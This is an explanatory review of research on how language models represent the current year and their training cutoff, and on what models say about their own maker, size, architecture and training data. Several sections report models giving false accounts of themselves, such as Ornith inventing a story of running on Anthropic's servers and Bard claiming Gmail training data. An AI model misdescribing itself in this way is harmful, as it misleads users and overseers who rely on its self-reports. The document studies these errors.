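A network could hold a good estimate of when its training data end even if the model gives the wrong cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked for such an estimate by measuring in two ways which year a model treats as current. The associative current year is the year at which the model's verb tenses switch from past to present or future. The declarative current year is the year the model gives when asked directly. Both differ from the training cutoff but should be close to it when the prompt contains no date, because the newest training text treats the time around the cutoff as the present.

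### The switch from "was" to "is"

Given the words "In 1960 there", a model usually continues with "was" or "were". Given "In 2040 there", it is more likely to continue with "will". Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this prompt with every year from 1950 to 2050. For each year y they added up the probabilities of the past forms ("was", "were") and of the present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). The associative current year is the first year for which

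p_y(past) < p_y(present or future).

Suppose that for 2022 a model gives the past forms a total of 60% and the present and future forms 35%, while for 2023 it gives them 45% and 50%. Its associative current year is then 2023. Present and future forms count together because English often uses the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this year in 13 base models. They also tried a version of the prompt that adds a month after the year.

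| Base model | End of training data | Yearly estimate | Monthly estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B and 1.4B | Sep 2020 | 2020 | Jan 2021 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Sep 2020 | 2019 | Jul 2020 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Sep 2020 | 2020 | May 2020 |
| GPT-J 6B | Sep 2020 | 2019 | Nov 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | 2022 | Jan 2023 |
| Falcon-RW 7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| RedPajama 7B | Jun 2023 | 2021 | Jan 2023 |
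| OLMo 2 1B | Dec 2023 | 2023 | Jan 2024 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Dec 2023 | 2024 | Jan 2029 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | Dec 2023 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |

The yearly estimate was right for four models, too early for eight and too late for one. Its average error was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method on the same models.

The monthly estimate was off by nine months on average, and more than half of the total error comes from OLMo 2 7B. Its monthly estimate was five years too late, although its yearly estimate was off by only one year. Without that model, the average error falls to less than five months. Van Adrichem and colleagues don't explain the outlier. The monthly prompt has an unusual word order ("In 2023 April there"), which may make the result less stable. For 12 of the 13 models, the monthly prompt put the switch in a later calendar year than the yearly prompt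 did.

The average error makes the method look less impressive than it is, because the models' training data end in only two years. Guessing 2023 for every model would give an average error of 1.15 years. The method's ability to separate the two groups is better evidence. It gave 2019 or 2020 for all five models whose data end in 2020, and a year from 2021 to 2024 for all eight whose data end in 2023. However, the models are not independent, since the five older ones all learned from the Pile and the three Llama models gave identical results.

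The switch also appears with other wordings, such as "In the magic show in 2015, there magically". In another test, van Adrichem and colleagues put the verb before the year and compared the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015". In all six models they tried, the probabilities of both versions rose towards the end of the training data and then dropped sharply.

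But the switch disappears when the prompt names an event instead of a year. Van Adrichem and colleagues wrote 29 prompts about events from 2010 to 2028, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there". The OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense throughout, even for events still in the future. The models have evidently learned which tenses go with which written years, but they do not seem to work out when an event takes place and compare that with a stored current date.

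Another way of estimating which year a model treats as the present gives much less accurate dates. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The larger models rated years as more alike the further they were from a reference point in the recent past or present. The estimated reference point was 2024 for GPT-4o and 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, whose stated cutoff is December 2023. Because other properties of the numbers also affected these estimates, the researchers set the reference point to 2025 for most of their analysis.

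### How the training text sets the switch

The training data of OLMo 2 are public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check whether the model's switch follows the text. They counted verb tenses in samples from both stages of pretraining, the first on a large collection of web text and the second on a smaller, higher-quality selection. One count covered only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The other covered any sentence containing both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They found the year at which each count switched from mostly past to mostly present or future.

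| Source of the estimate | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of sentences with both | 2017 | 2023 |

All four estimates moved to later dates in the second stage. In the 1B model, the associative year stayed between 2020 and 2022 throughout the first stage, rose to 2023 or 2024 in the second, and changed little during post-training. The exact-phrase count also predicted the models' tense probabilities across all years better than the overall frequency of each tense did. Its cross-entropy, which is lower for a closer match, was 0.34–0.36, compared with 0.48–0.74 for the overall frequencies.

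The associative year therefore depends on the model's own training text. If the year had been copied from GPT-3.5's cutoff, it would not have moved when the pretraining data changed. The two stages also differ in other ways, so the evidence would be stronger if someone had altered only the tenses or years in the pretraining text.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that years form a smooth line inside language models because of how often words occur together in text. Such arrangements can survive the loss of some of that text, as the circle formed by the months did when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together.

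### The year a model states

Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the declarative current year by averaging the years a model gave in response to ten prompts. They gave base models unfinished sentences such as "Today, the year is" and post-trained models questions such as "As of today, what is the year?".

Before post-training, the answers varied widely between prompts. The base version of OLMo 2 1B gave an average year of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the 7B version gave an average of 2016. On average, the base models gave their chosen year a probability of about 6%. After fine-tuning on example conversations, both models answered 2023 to every prompt that produced a year, with an average probability of 60% for the 1B model and 52.5% for the 7B model. The most common year in those conversations was also 2023.

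Experiments with altered fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 1B show that fine-tuning helped both by teaching the model to answer questions and by supplying the year. The version without years in its fine-tuning data still gave the same year each time, so practice at answering questions was enough to make the answers consistent. But that year was 2021, with an average probability of only 19%, while the control model answered 2023 with an average probability of 47.5%. In the versions with shifted years in their fine-tuning data, the answer shifted accordingly.

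The version without years comes closest to testing whether a model can state the year that its verb tenses imply. The base model's tenses switched at 2023, so if the answer were based on them, the model should have output 2023 rather than 2021. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning may have shifted the tense-based year slightly, and van Adrichem and colleagues don't report that year for this version.

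### Swapping part of the internal state

After ordinary fine-tuning, both measures are within a year of the end of the training data. One stored date could produce both answers, or two separate mechanisms could happen to agree. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell which.

As the network processes a text, it keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called the token's internal state, which every layer updates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained simple formulas to estimate dates from the internal states of Llama 2. For the 70B model, the estimates explained about 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 75% of the variation in when news headlines appeared. But these are dates of past events, not the current year, and the network may not use all the information that a formula can extract from it.

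Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore changed the internal state and watched what happened to the verb. For a pair of prompts, the experiment works like this:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "In 2040, there", and save the internal state at the last token of the year.
2. Run it on a base prompt, such as "In 1960, there", and pause at the same token and layer.
3. Replace one small part of the internal state with the matching part from the source prompt, and leave the rest alone.
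4. Let the model finish. If that part carries the information that decides the tense, the model should now continue "In 1960, there" with "will".

The part they swapped was one-dimensional, which means that it is a single number measured along one direction in the list. If h is the internal state and d is a direction of length 1, the new state is

h_new = h_base + (d · h_source − d · h_base) × d.

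Suppose the state has only two numbers, with h_base = (3, 1), h_source = (−1, 2) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The base state's component along d is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the source state's is 1.0. The swap subtracts 1.6 × d from the base state, which gives (2.04, −0.28). This changes the component along d to 1.0, matching the source, and leaves the component at right angles to d unchanged.

Distributed alignment search finds the direction automatically. It starts with some d, tries the swap on many pairs of prompts and adjusts d until the verb follows the source prompt as often as possible. Van Adrichem and colleagues used 20,480 pairs for the search in OLMo 2 7B and a separate 1,024 for testing. The years in the prompts ranged from 1000 to 4000. They found a direction at the last token of the year that controlled the verb's tense, from layer 4 to layer 22 of the network's 32.

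Several controls suggest that this result reflects something the network learned:

| Control | Swaps that gave the expected tense |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 14% |
| Search repeated in an untrained network | 0% |
| Source prompt without a number, such as "In summary there" | 0–46%, depending on the layer |
| Source prompt in which a year-like number is part of a sum | 91–100% in layers 1 to 8, 35% in layer 22 |
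| Prompts in capital letters | 74% at best |

The 14% for random directions is no better than doing nothing, because 14% of the pairs already had the same tense in both prompts. In the early layers, a number from a sum, such as 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945 is", could replace the year and set the tense. The direction there seems to carry the size of any four-digit number. It becomes specific to years only in later layers.

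The experiment found how the network represents the year in the prompt, not a place where it stores "2023" as the present. The present is implicit in the point at which later layers switch tenses. The swaps are weak evidence of exactly where that point is, because the years ranged from 1000 to 4000 and most pairs probably compared years far from 2023.

A swap along a learned direction can also have a stronger effect than anything the network does by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared such swaps with swaps of the whole internal state, which involve no search. In one small model judging film reviews, swapping along the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole state. Most of this excess came from the search, which favors large effects. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that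 a swap can even work by activating a pathway the network normally doesn't use. They consider this less likely for swaps in the running internal state than for swaps inside a layer. Van Adrichem and colleagues made their swaps in the running internal state, but their results still need support from a method that does not search for a direction.

### Switching off layers

Van Adrichem and colleagues also used such a method. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The researchers switched off one of these parts in five consecutive layers, for one token at a time, by setting its output to zero, and measured how much the gap between the past and future probabilities changed.

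Across 70 prompts, the largest changes came from early layers at the year's tokens and from late layers at the final token. This fits the results of the swaps and resembles how language models recall facts, where early layers gather information about the subject of a sentence and later layers use it to choose the next word. The model appears to recall which tense goes with a year much as it recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

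The stated year had no such consistent location. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested four ways of asking for it ("What is the current year?", "Current year:", "What is the date today?" and "Date today:"), with ten variations of each. Results were similar within each group of ten, but the tokens and layers that mattered differed between groups. The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. Language models tend to attend heavily to any first token, so switching it off can disrupt many tasks.

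Van Adrichem and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce the two years, but their evidence is weaker for the stated year. They did not report searching for a direction that controls it, and they measured only the first three digits of the answer, such as "202". They also seem to have tested the base version of OLMo 2 7B, judging by the model's name and the examples they added to make it answer with a year. If so, the model had not yet had the fine-tuning that gives it a settled answer, and a consistent mechanism might appear only after that training.

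### Attempts to change the year

If both answers came from one stored date, changing that date should change both. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 1B:

- A system prompt that gives the target year. They used a version of the model that had practised with the system prompt "The current year is 2023".
- Fine-tuning on conversations in which they had shifted every year.
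- Weight editing, which makes a small, calculated change to the parameters of chosen layers. They used one edit aimed at the stated year and another aimed at the links between years and tenses.

Each cell in the table gives the stated year first and the tense-based year second.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edit to stated year | Edit to tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 1988, 2023 | 2023, 1988 |
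| 2008 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2020 | 2008, 2022 | 2023, 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029, 2029 | 2030, 2029 | 2029, 2022 | 2023, 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2041, 2020 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2058, 2022 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2223, 2020 | 2022, 2223 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested the system prompt with all 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. The stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, but the tense-based year matched it in only 1.7%, or about six cases. Those six may be coincidences, because the tense-based year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the target was. Zhao and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that prompting does not change a model's internal state of time.

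Other models show a less tidy pattern:

| Model | Stated year matches | Tense-based year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A date in the system prompt can change a model's verb tenses. In Qwen3.5-27B, it moved the year implied by those tenses to the exact target more than half the time. In Gemma 3 4B, it changed the implied year more often than the year the model stated. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 9B Qwen model did far worse than the 2B one. The gap between 94.6% and 1.7% is therefore an extreme result from one small model, although none of the models reliably changed both years.

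A date in the system prompt can also affect answers that have nothing to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, changed only that date and found that scores on a mathematics test varied by up to 14 percentage points, with no pattern in which dates helped.

Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the tense-based year forwards but not backwards. With targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, it moved to 2029, 2040 and 2050. With each of the four targets before 2020, it was 2020. This is probably because the pretraining text contains many sentences that put years such as 2010 in the past, and a short period of fine-tuning can't outweigh them. It contains far fewer about 2035, so new examples can more easily set the tense for that year.

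The same explanation could account for the failure at 2223. Shifting the years by 200 turns sentences about the 2010s into sentences about the 2210s, but leaves few examples for the decades just after 2023. The associative year is the first year at which the tense switches, so it would stay the same.

Van Adrichem and colleagues edited model weights to change either the associative year, at which the model's tenses switch, or the stated year. Editing the tenses brought the associative year to within six years of the target in all eight cases, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. They made this edit with sentences that began "In [year] he" or "During [year] they", and it also worked on their test prompts with "there". Editing the stated year produced the exact target in all eight cases, but the tenses still switched between 2020 and 2023.

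A successful edit doesn't show where the network stores something. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports that knowing where a fact appears to be located explains at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in how well edits work. Makelov and colleagues found that an edit can succeed in a layer that does not contain the fact. The separate effects also don't completely rule out a shared date, because each edit could have changed only a later step between that date and one of the answers, leaving the other answer the same. But the edits, together with the fact that the two years appear at different stages of training, make a single shared date unlikely in OLMo 2 1B.

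A model can also recall outdated facts, and researchers have tried to change that from inside the network. *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) describes adding the internal state produced by a year number to several layers while the model answers a question such as who the US president is. This makes answers from that year more likely. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) applies a similar method to year-related features in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. The aim in both papers was to make the model recall facts from a chosen year rather than to change the year it takes as the present.

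### From the current year to the training cutoff

The OLMo 2 network contains a good estimate of when its training data end, which shows in its verb tenses, but the year the model states appears to come from somewhere else. If the same is true of training cutoffs, a model could give a date that is years too early even though its tenses switch at about the right time. One could test this in gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public, by using a hundred or so prompts of the form "In [year] there" to see whether its tenses switch near June 2024 or near September 2021, the cutoff it gave.

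It isn't clear how far the results apply to such models. The swaps were done in a model with 7 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning and editing experiments in one with about a billion. The behaviour of larger models suggests that the end of the training data leaves a trace that instructions don't remove. Li and colleagues had models forecast the answers to Metaculus questions and told them to ignore what they knew about later events. GPT-5.1's Brier score still worsened abruptly by about 0.13 for events after September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 for events after January 2025. Human forecasters did almost equally well on questions from before and after the models' cutoffs (0.232 and 0.243), so the later questions were not much harder. But this trace consists of knowledge about events and could exist without any internal estimate of the date.

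Asking a model for the current year is also different from asking for its training cutoff. If a model's training data end in December 2023 and someone uses it in 2026, the correct answers are three years apart. Fine-tuning conversations can teach a model to say that the year is 2023 without containing any information about when its training data end.

Nobody has shown that a model can use its tense-based year to answer a question about itself. The nearest result is about the order in which a model learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the people's names with invented ones so the model couldn't use what it already knew. A simple formula applied to the model's internal state could distinguish names in the first set from names in the last with about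 90% accuracy.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then took a model that had learned two sets in sequence and trained it to identify which set a name came from. It was right for 79.8% of names left out of this extra training, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore learn to report a trace left in its internal state by earlier training. But this model needed thousands of labelled examples, and it is not known whether it could learn to do this without them. The trace also reflects the order of training rather than calendar dates. Developers usually shuffle their pretraining text, so a model does not learn about 2022 before 2023.

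For a more direct test, researchers could take the edited version of OLMo 2 1B whose tenses switch at 2041 and ask for its training cutoff in many wordings, without a system prompt. An answer near 2041 would be good evidence that the model bases its stated cutoff on the year its tenses switch. If the answer stayed the same as before the edit, the model probably gets its cutoff from another source, as it seems to do with the current year.

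## What do models say about their maker, size, architecture and training data?

The verb tenses OLMo 2 uses show roughly when its training text ends, but that text contains no comparable clue to the model's size or number of layers. Researchers have rarely asked models for such specifications and checked the answers. They have much more data on the simpler question of whether a model gives the right name and maker.

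### Answers about size and architecture

Models with published specifications would be easy to test directly. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) lists several of these specifications. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 7.61 billion parameters and a default context window (the longest text a model can process at once) of 32,768 tokens, and Qwen3-32B has 32.8 billion parameters. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's documentation gives the context window, 1,050,000 tokens, but not the size or architecture, so nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-5.5's answers about those.

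Scoring the answers would take some care. The Qwen2.5 model's context window has two defensible lengths, the original and the 131,072 tokens it reaches with an extension method called YaRN. Some names also include the model's size, so a model whose system prompt calls it Qwen3-32B can report 32 billion parameters from the name alone. The number of layers would be a better question, because it rarely appears in a name.

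No large study of this kind seems to exist, so the main evidence is a handful of single answers.

| Model | Answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | It is Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Claude (version not given) | 100 to 1,000 billion parameters | Not published |
| Ornith 1.5 35B | It is Claude, running on Anthropic's infrastructure | Ornith, running locally |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | It is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in April 2024 | Qwen3 Coder Flash, from Alibaba |
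| Bard | Its training data include Gmail | They do not, according to Google |

The Gemini answer comes from the AI company Opper, which asked six models for their exact version and context window. Gemini 3 Flash named the right maker but a much older version, and praised that version's context window. The range for Claude comes from a forum thread, *How many parameters does an LLM model have?*, where a user asked Claude about the sizes of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Claude replied that the figures were undisclosed, then gave a range whose upper end was ten times the lower. The estimate covered all three companies' models, so it was not specific to Claude.

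In *Who Am I?*, Wei (2026) asked five models which model they were and compared their answers with the records of Ollama, the program that ran them. One model, Ornith, invented a coherent account of running on Anthropic's systems. Another alternated between Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen within one conversation. Two Qwen models named their family but said they didn't know their version. Ollama also records each model's parameter count and context length, so the same setup could provide the missing test of whether models report these correctly.

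Answers about architecture can be more detailed. In *Another Blueprint In The Wall*, Khadangi (2026) held 60 sessions with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, asking about the limits of their current design and the design they would prefer. Many answers began with a warning that the model could not inspect its own construction. In one or two of every ten sessions, the model then gave exact dimensions, equations and layer counts. GPT-6 Astra specified six input blocks, four reusable core blocks and six output blocks. Claude Opus 5 put its design at about 10.6 billion parameters, and Grok 4.6 chose 48 blocks with 64 experts, four of them active at a time.

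These figures describe imagined successors, so they are neither right nor wrong. They could easily mislead someone who saw them without the warning, and some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wording read like a description of the existing model. The designs from all four companies shared an outline of persistent internal memory, a variable amount of computation and separate checking steps. Nearly all of these components already appear in published research, so general text is the most likely source. The shared outline also depended on the wording of the request, and the designs varied much more when Khadangi removed one element of the request.

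Only the two Claude models proposed reading raw bytes instead of tokens, and they did so in every session. This could come from something specific to Anthropic's training or from a published design described in both models' training data. The experiment can't show which.

### Bard and Gmail

In March 2023, the AI researcher Kate Crawford posted an answer from Google's chatbot Bard about its training data. According to ACS's *Google denies training its AI with your emails*, Bard listed Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Overflow, data from partner companies, and internal Google data, including Search and Gmail. Crawford assumed the Gmail claim was wrong, because otherwise Google would be breaking the law. Google replied that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data", and the software developer Simon Willison reached the same conclusion on his blog.

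Google later added that Bard has no ability to determine such facts. A post on the blog beSpacific criticised Google's denial because it covered only "personal" Gmail data and used only the present tense. That objection is fair, but it doesn't make Bard's answer better evidence. Anyone who knew only that Google had made the chatbot could have guessed that it learned from Gmail, and Bard would probably have given the same list whether or not Google had used the emails.

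### How often models give another model's name

Identity confusion is when a model claims to be another model or to come from another developer. This affects answers about size and architecture because a model that claims to be another is likely to give that model's specifications. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* quotes a possible example from Qwen3 Coder Flash, which gave April 2024 as the release date of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic released that model in June 2024, but its stated training cutoff is April 2024. Qwen3 Coder Flash may have learned the cutoff date and given it as the release date, though a single match could be a coincidence.

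In an early systematic study (*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, 2024), Li, Zhuang and colleagues asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions, stopping at the first confused answer. Seven models (25.93%) gave one, and the most common error was naming the wrong maker. The paper's text counts two proprietary models among the seven, but one table counts three, which would bring the total to eight models, or 30%.

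Later surveys asked plain questions on a larger scale. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* covers 102 models, each with 32 different prompts. *Who do LLMs self identify as* covers 190 models and uses eight short questions in eight languages, asked five times each. Both surveys left out services that appeared to add a hidden system prompt. The *Data Explorer* from ZenMux, a company that sells access to models, contains 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages and includes models from autumn 2026.

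| Source | Models | Models wrong at least once | Answers with a wrong name or maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 27 | 26% | – |
| *Some models don’t identify with their official name* | 102 | 37% | – |
| *Who do LLMs self identify as* | 190 | about 60% | about 8% |
| ZenMux | 48 | – | 8.2% |

The rise from 26% to 60% doesn't show that the problem is growing, because more answers give a model more chances to make a mistake. With eight questions, eight languages and five repeats, each of the 190 models answered 320 times. A model that errs in 1% of its answers would then err at least once with a probability of

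1 − 0.99³²⁰ ≈ 96%.

The median model gave a wrong name in fewer than 1% of its answers, which is three at most.

A minority of models make most of the errors. In ZenMux's data, 16 of the 48 models named their maker correctly every time, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named its maker correctly in only 8.4% of answers and named OpenAI in 77.1%. Other models failed by not naming any maker. GPT-5.5 was correct 87.8% of the time, and the rest of its answers were refusals or gave no maker.

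How often a model names its maker can depend heavily on the language of the question. Tencent's Hy3 preview named its maker in 98.2% of its answers in simplified Chinese but only 0.9% in French. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 100% of its answers in English but only 67.3% in simplified Chinese. This is probably because developers write most of their identity examples in a few languages, so in other languages the model gives whatever name its training text makes most probable.

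A model with a perfect score in these surveys may still describe its specifications wrongly, because they depend on the version as well as the maker. ZenMux scores only the maker, so it would have counted Gemini 3 Flash's answer to Opper as correct. The share of models that would describe the wrong architecture is therefore probably well above 8%. A perfect score also applies only to the questions in that survey. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, for example, named Google in all its answers to ZenMux but said it was Grok in Opper's poll of 40 models.

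### Indirect questions and newer versions

*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, in 90 or 120 conversations each. The models directly claimed a wrong identity in 0 to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-5.4 Nano, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 3.3 70B were at or near zero. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

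Indirect questions can reveal confusion that plain ones miss. MiniMax M2.7 named its maker in 93.6% of the answers that ZenMux collected, yet it claimed a wrong identity in more than 60% of its conversations with Krishna and Jain. But Krishna and Jain acknowledge that their method may have produced some of the confusion. A language model judged all the conversations, and a manual check showed that it didn't consistently separate direct claims from hedged ones.

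The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers strengthened their identity training, but they did not test this. ZenMux's data show that newer versions can also get worse:

| Earlier model | Correct maker | Later model | Correct maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 64.2% | GLM-5.3 Prime | 98.5% |
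| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | Grok 4.7 | 94.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 96.3% | MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96.6% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.4% |

Such large drops make more sense if the answer depends on whether the developer included enough identity examples in the latest round of training. They would be surprising if models learned who they were as a by-product of becoming more capable.

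### Leading questions, reasoning and the system prompt

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) asked several models which version of Claude they were. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0. The question assumes that the model is Claude, so the answers partly reflect how readily a model accepts a suggestion. *Who do LLMs self identify as* controls for this by also asking models whether they were assistants with invented names. Models most often said yes to being Qwen, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but almost never to being Llama or Mistral, so they weren't agreeing to every name.

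Lehr and colleagues describe the confusion as a weakness of models that answer without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning might help by bringing up contradictory evidence, but it can also start from the wrong name. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, a reasoning model, wrote "As ChatGPT, I should respond" before answering, and it had the highest rate of wrong names (77%) among the 102 models. When asked how it knew its identity, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote that identity was a property of its weights, training data and architecture. Kimi K2.5 wrote in one conversation that it couldn't inspect its weights to check.

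A model usually identifies itself by the name in its system prompt. Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o a list of words such as "me" and "them" and asked it to match each with "GPT" or "Gemini". It matched GPT with the first-person words and Gemini with the others 98% of the time when its name in the system prompt was ChatGPT, but 6% of the time when the name was Gemini.

### Does a difference in outputs rule out copying?

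Li and colleagues argue that identity confusion comes from hallucination rather than copied models. Their comparison of outputs works like this:

1. Give two models the same questions and collect their answers.
2. Work out how often each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs, appears in each model's answers.
3. Calculate the Euclidean distance between the two sets of frequencies, √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the two models' frequencies for part of speech i.

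For example, suppose one model's text is 25% nouns and 15% verbs, and another's is 22% nouns and 19% verbs, with no other differences. The distance between them is √(3² + 4²) = 5 percentage points.

Two versions of GPT-2 were close together by this measure. Models with identity confusion were generally much further from the models they named. Li and colleagues conclude that these models are distinct from the ones they named and that the wrong names are hallucinations.

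The comparison is reasonable evidence against the simplest accusation, that a company was selling access to ChatGPT under its own name. It could fail even for that accusation, because a system prompt asking for short answers or bullet points would change the frequencies. The results also depend on the questions, as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, looked similar on one set and quite different on another.

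The argument's larger gap is that a developer can train a new model on ChatGPT's answers without copying ChatGPT. A few thousand of those answers, mixed with millions of other examples, could teach the model to call itself ChatGPT without making its general style match ChatGPT's. Such a model would pass the test as distinct even though it learned its wrong name from ChatGPT's outputs.

An answer can be both a hallucination and a result of copying. "Hallucination" means an unfounded answer, and training on another model's outputs is one way a model could come to give one. Li and colleagues also assumed that the developers were acting in good faith, so their study was not designed to detect the misuse of another company's model.

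### How other models' self-descriptions reach the training data

One way a model can learn to name the wrong maker is from the public web. People post their conversations with chatbots, and web crawls collect the posts, so a sentence such as "I am ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI" ends up in the pretraining text for later models from every company. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, nearly all text written as an AI assistant came from ChatGPT, so a new model that learned to talk like an assistant could easily learn the name too. The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation in 2023 after its Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. The company denied that Spark was ChatGPT and blamed training data that contained OpenAI links.

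Articles about models spread specifications in the same way, including unofficial ones. Li and colleagues' own table lists 1,800 billion parameters for GPT-4, a figure OpenAI has never published. A later model trained on the table could repeat that number as a fact about GPT-4 or, if it identifies itself as GPT-4, about itself.

A model can also learn the wrong name from synthetic data. Writing example conversations by hand is expensive, so developers often have an existing model write them. If that model mentions its name in a few answers and nobody removes them, the new model learns to give the same name. Developers also reuse each other's datasets, so the name can reach a model whose developer never used the model that wrote the conversations.

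Distillation is the most deliberate form of this. A developer collects many answers from a strong model, called the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. The aim is to transfer the teacher's abilities, but the student also learns from any answers in which the teacher describes itself. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude, using about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

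These routes have similar effects, but a version of the March 2018 test for cutoffs could separate them. Researchers would replace ChatGPT's name with an invented one in the synthetic conversations only. If a model fine-tuned on those conversations still called itself ChatGPT, the name must have come from its pretraining text.

### What a wrong name proves

In a survey by Li and colleagues, 30% of 208 respondents thought identity confusion might mean that one model had plagiarised another. A wrong name can be evidence of plagiarism, but the evidence is weaker if models often give that name without having learned from the other model's outputs.

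Suppose that a share p of developers train on the outputs of assistant X. Their models give X's name with probability s, and other models give it with probability b. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model which gives X's name learned from X's outputs is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)b).

With invented values of p = 20% and s = 50%, the result is 56% if b is 10%, but only 24% if b is 40%. Many models could pick up a widely discussed name such as ChatGPT from the web, so it is weak evidence compared with a less common name.

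When three Kimi K2 models gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95–100% of the time, and *Who do LLMs self identify as* treats such consistency as support for distillation. But Ai2's OLMo Instruct models were about as consistent in calling themselves ChatGPT, so consistency alone is not enough to show distillation. Kimi's answers are more suspicious than OLMo's because people have written less about Claude than about ChatGPT. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot AI is a separate reason to suspect distillation.

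Distillation explains other cases poorly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named OpenAI in 77.1% of its answers and Anthropic in 0.3%, although Anthropic is the company that accused DeepSeek of distillation. LongCat 2.5 preview, from the Chinese company Meituan, named Anthropic in 41.2% of its answers, but the rest named about 40 different makers, including Ford and Zoom. In *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, a commenter reports that models trained on text from before 2022, with no name in their fine-tuning data, call themselves Siri or Alexa. If so, a model can take an assistant's name simply because people write about that assistant.

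The same reasoning applies to Claude models that call themselves DeepSeek or Qwen in Chinese. Anthropic could have trained them on those models' outputs, but Chinese web text from 2025 onwards probably contains many of DeepSeek's self-introductions, which would be enough to cause this.

A model that names its maker correctly may still have been trained on another model's output, because the developer can delete the other model's name from the data or add examples with the right one. By the time Li and colleagues tested Spark, it answered every identity question with the same statement that iFlytek had developed it. We can't infer from that answer what Spark was trained on in 2023.

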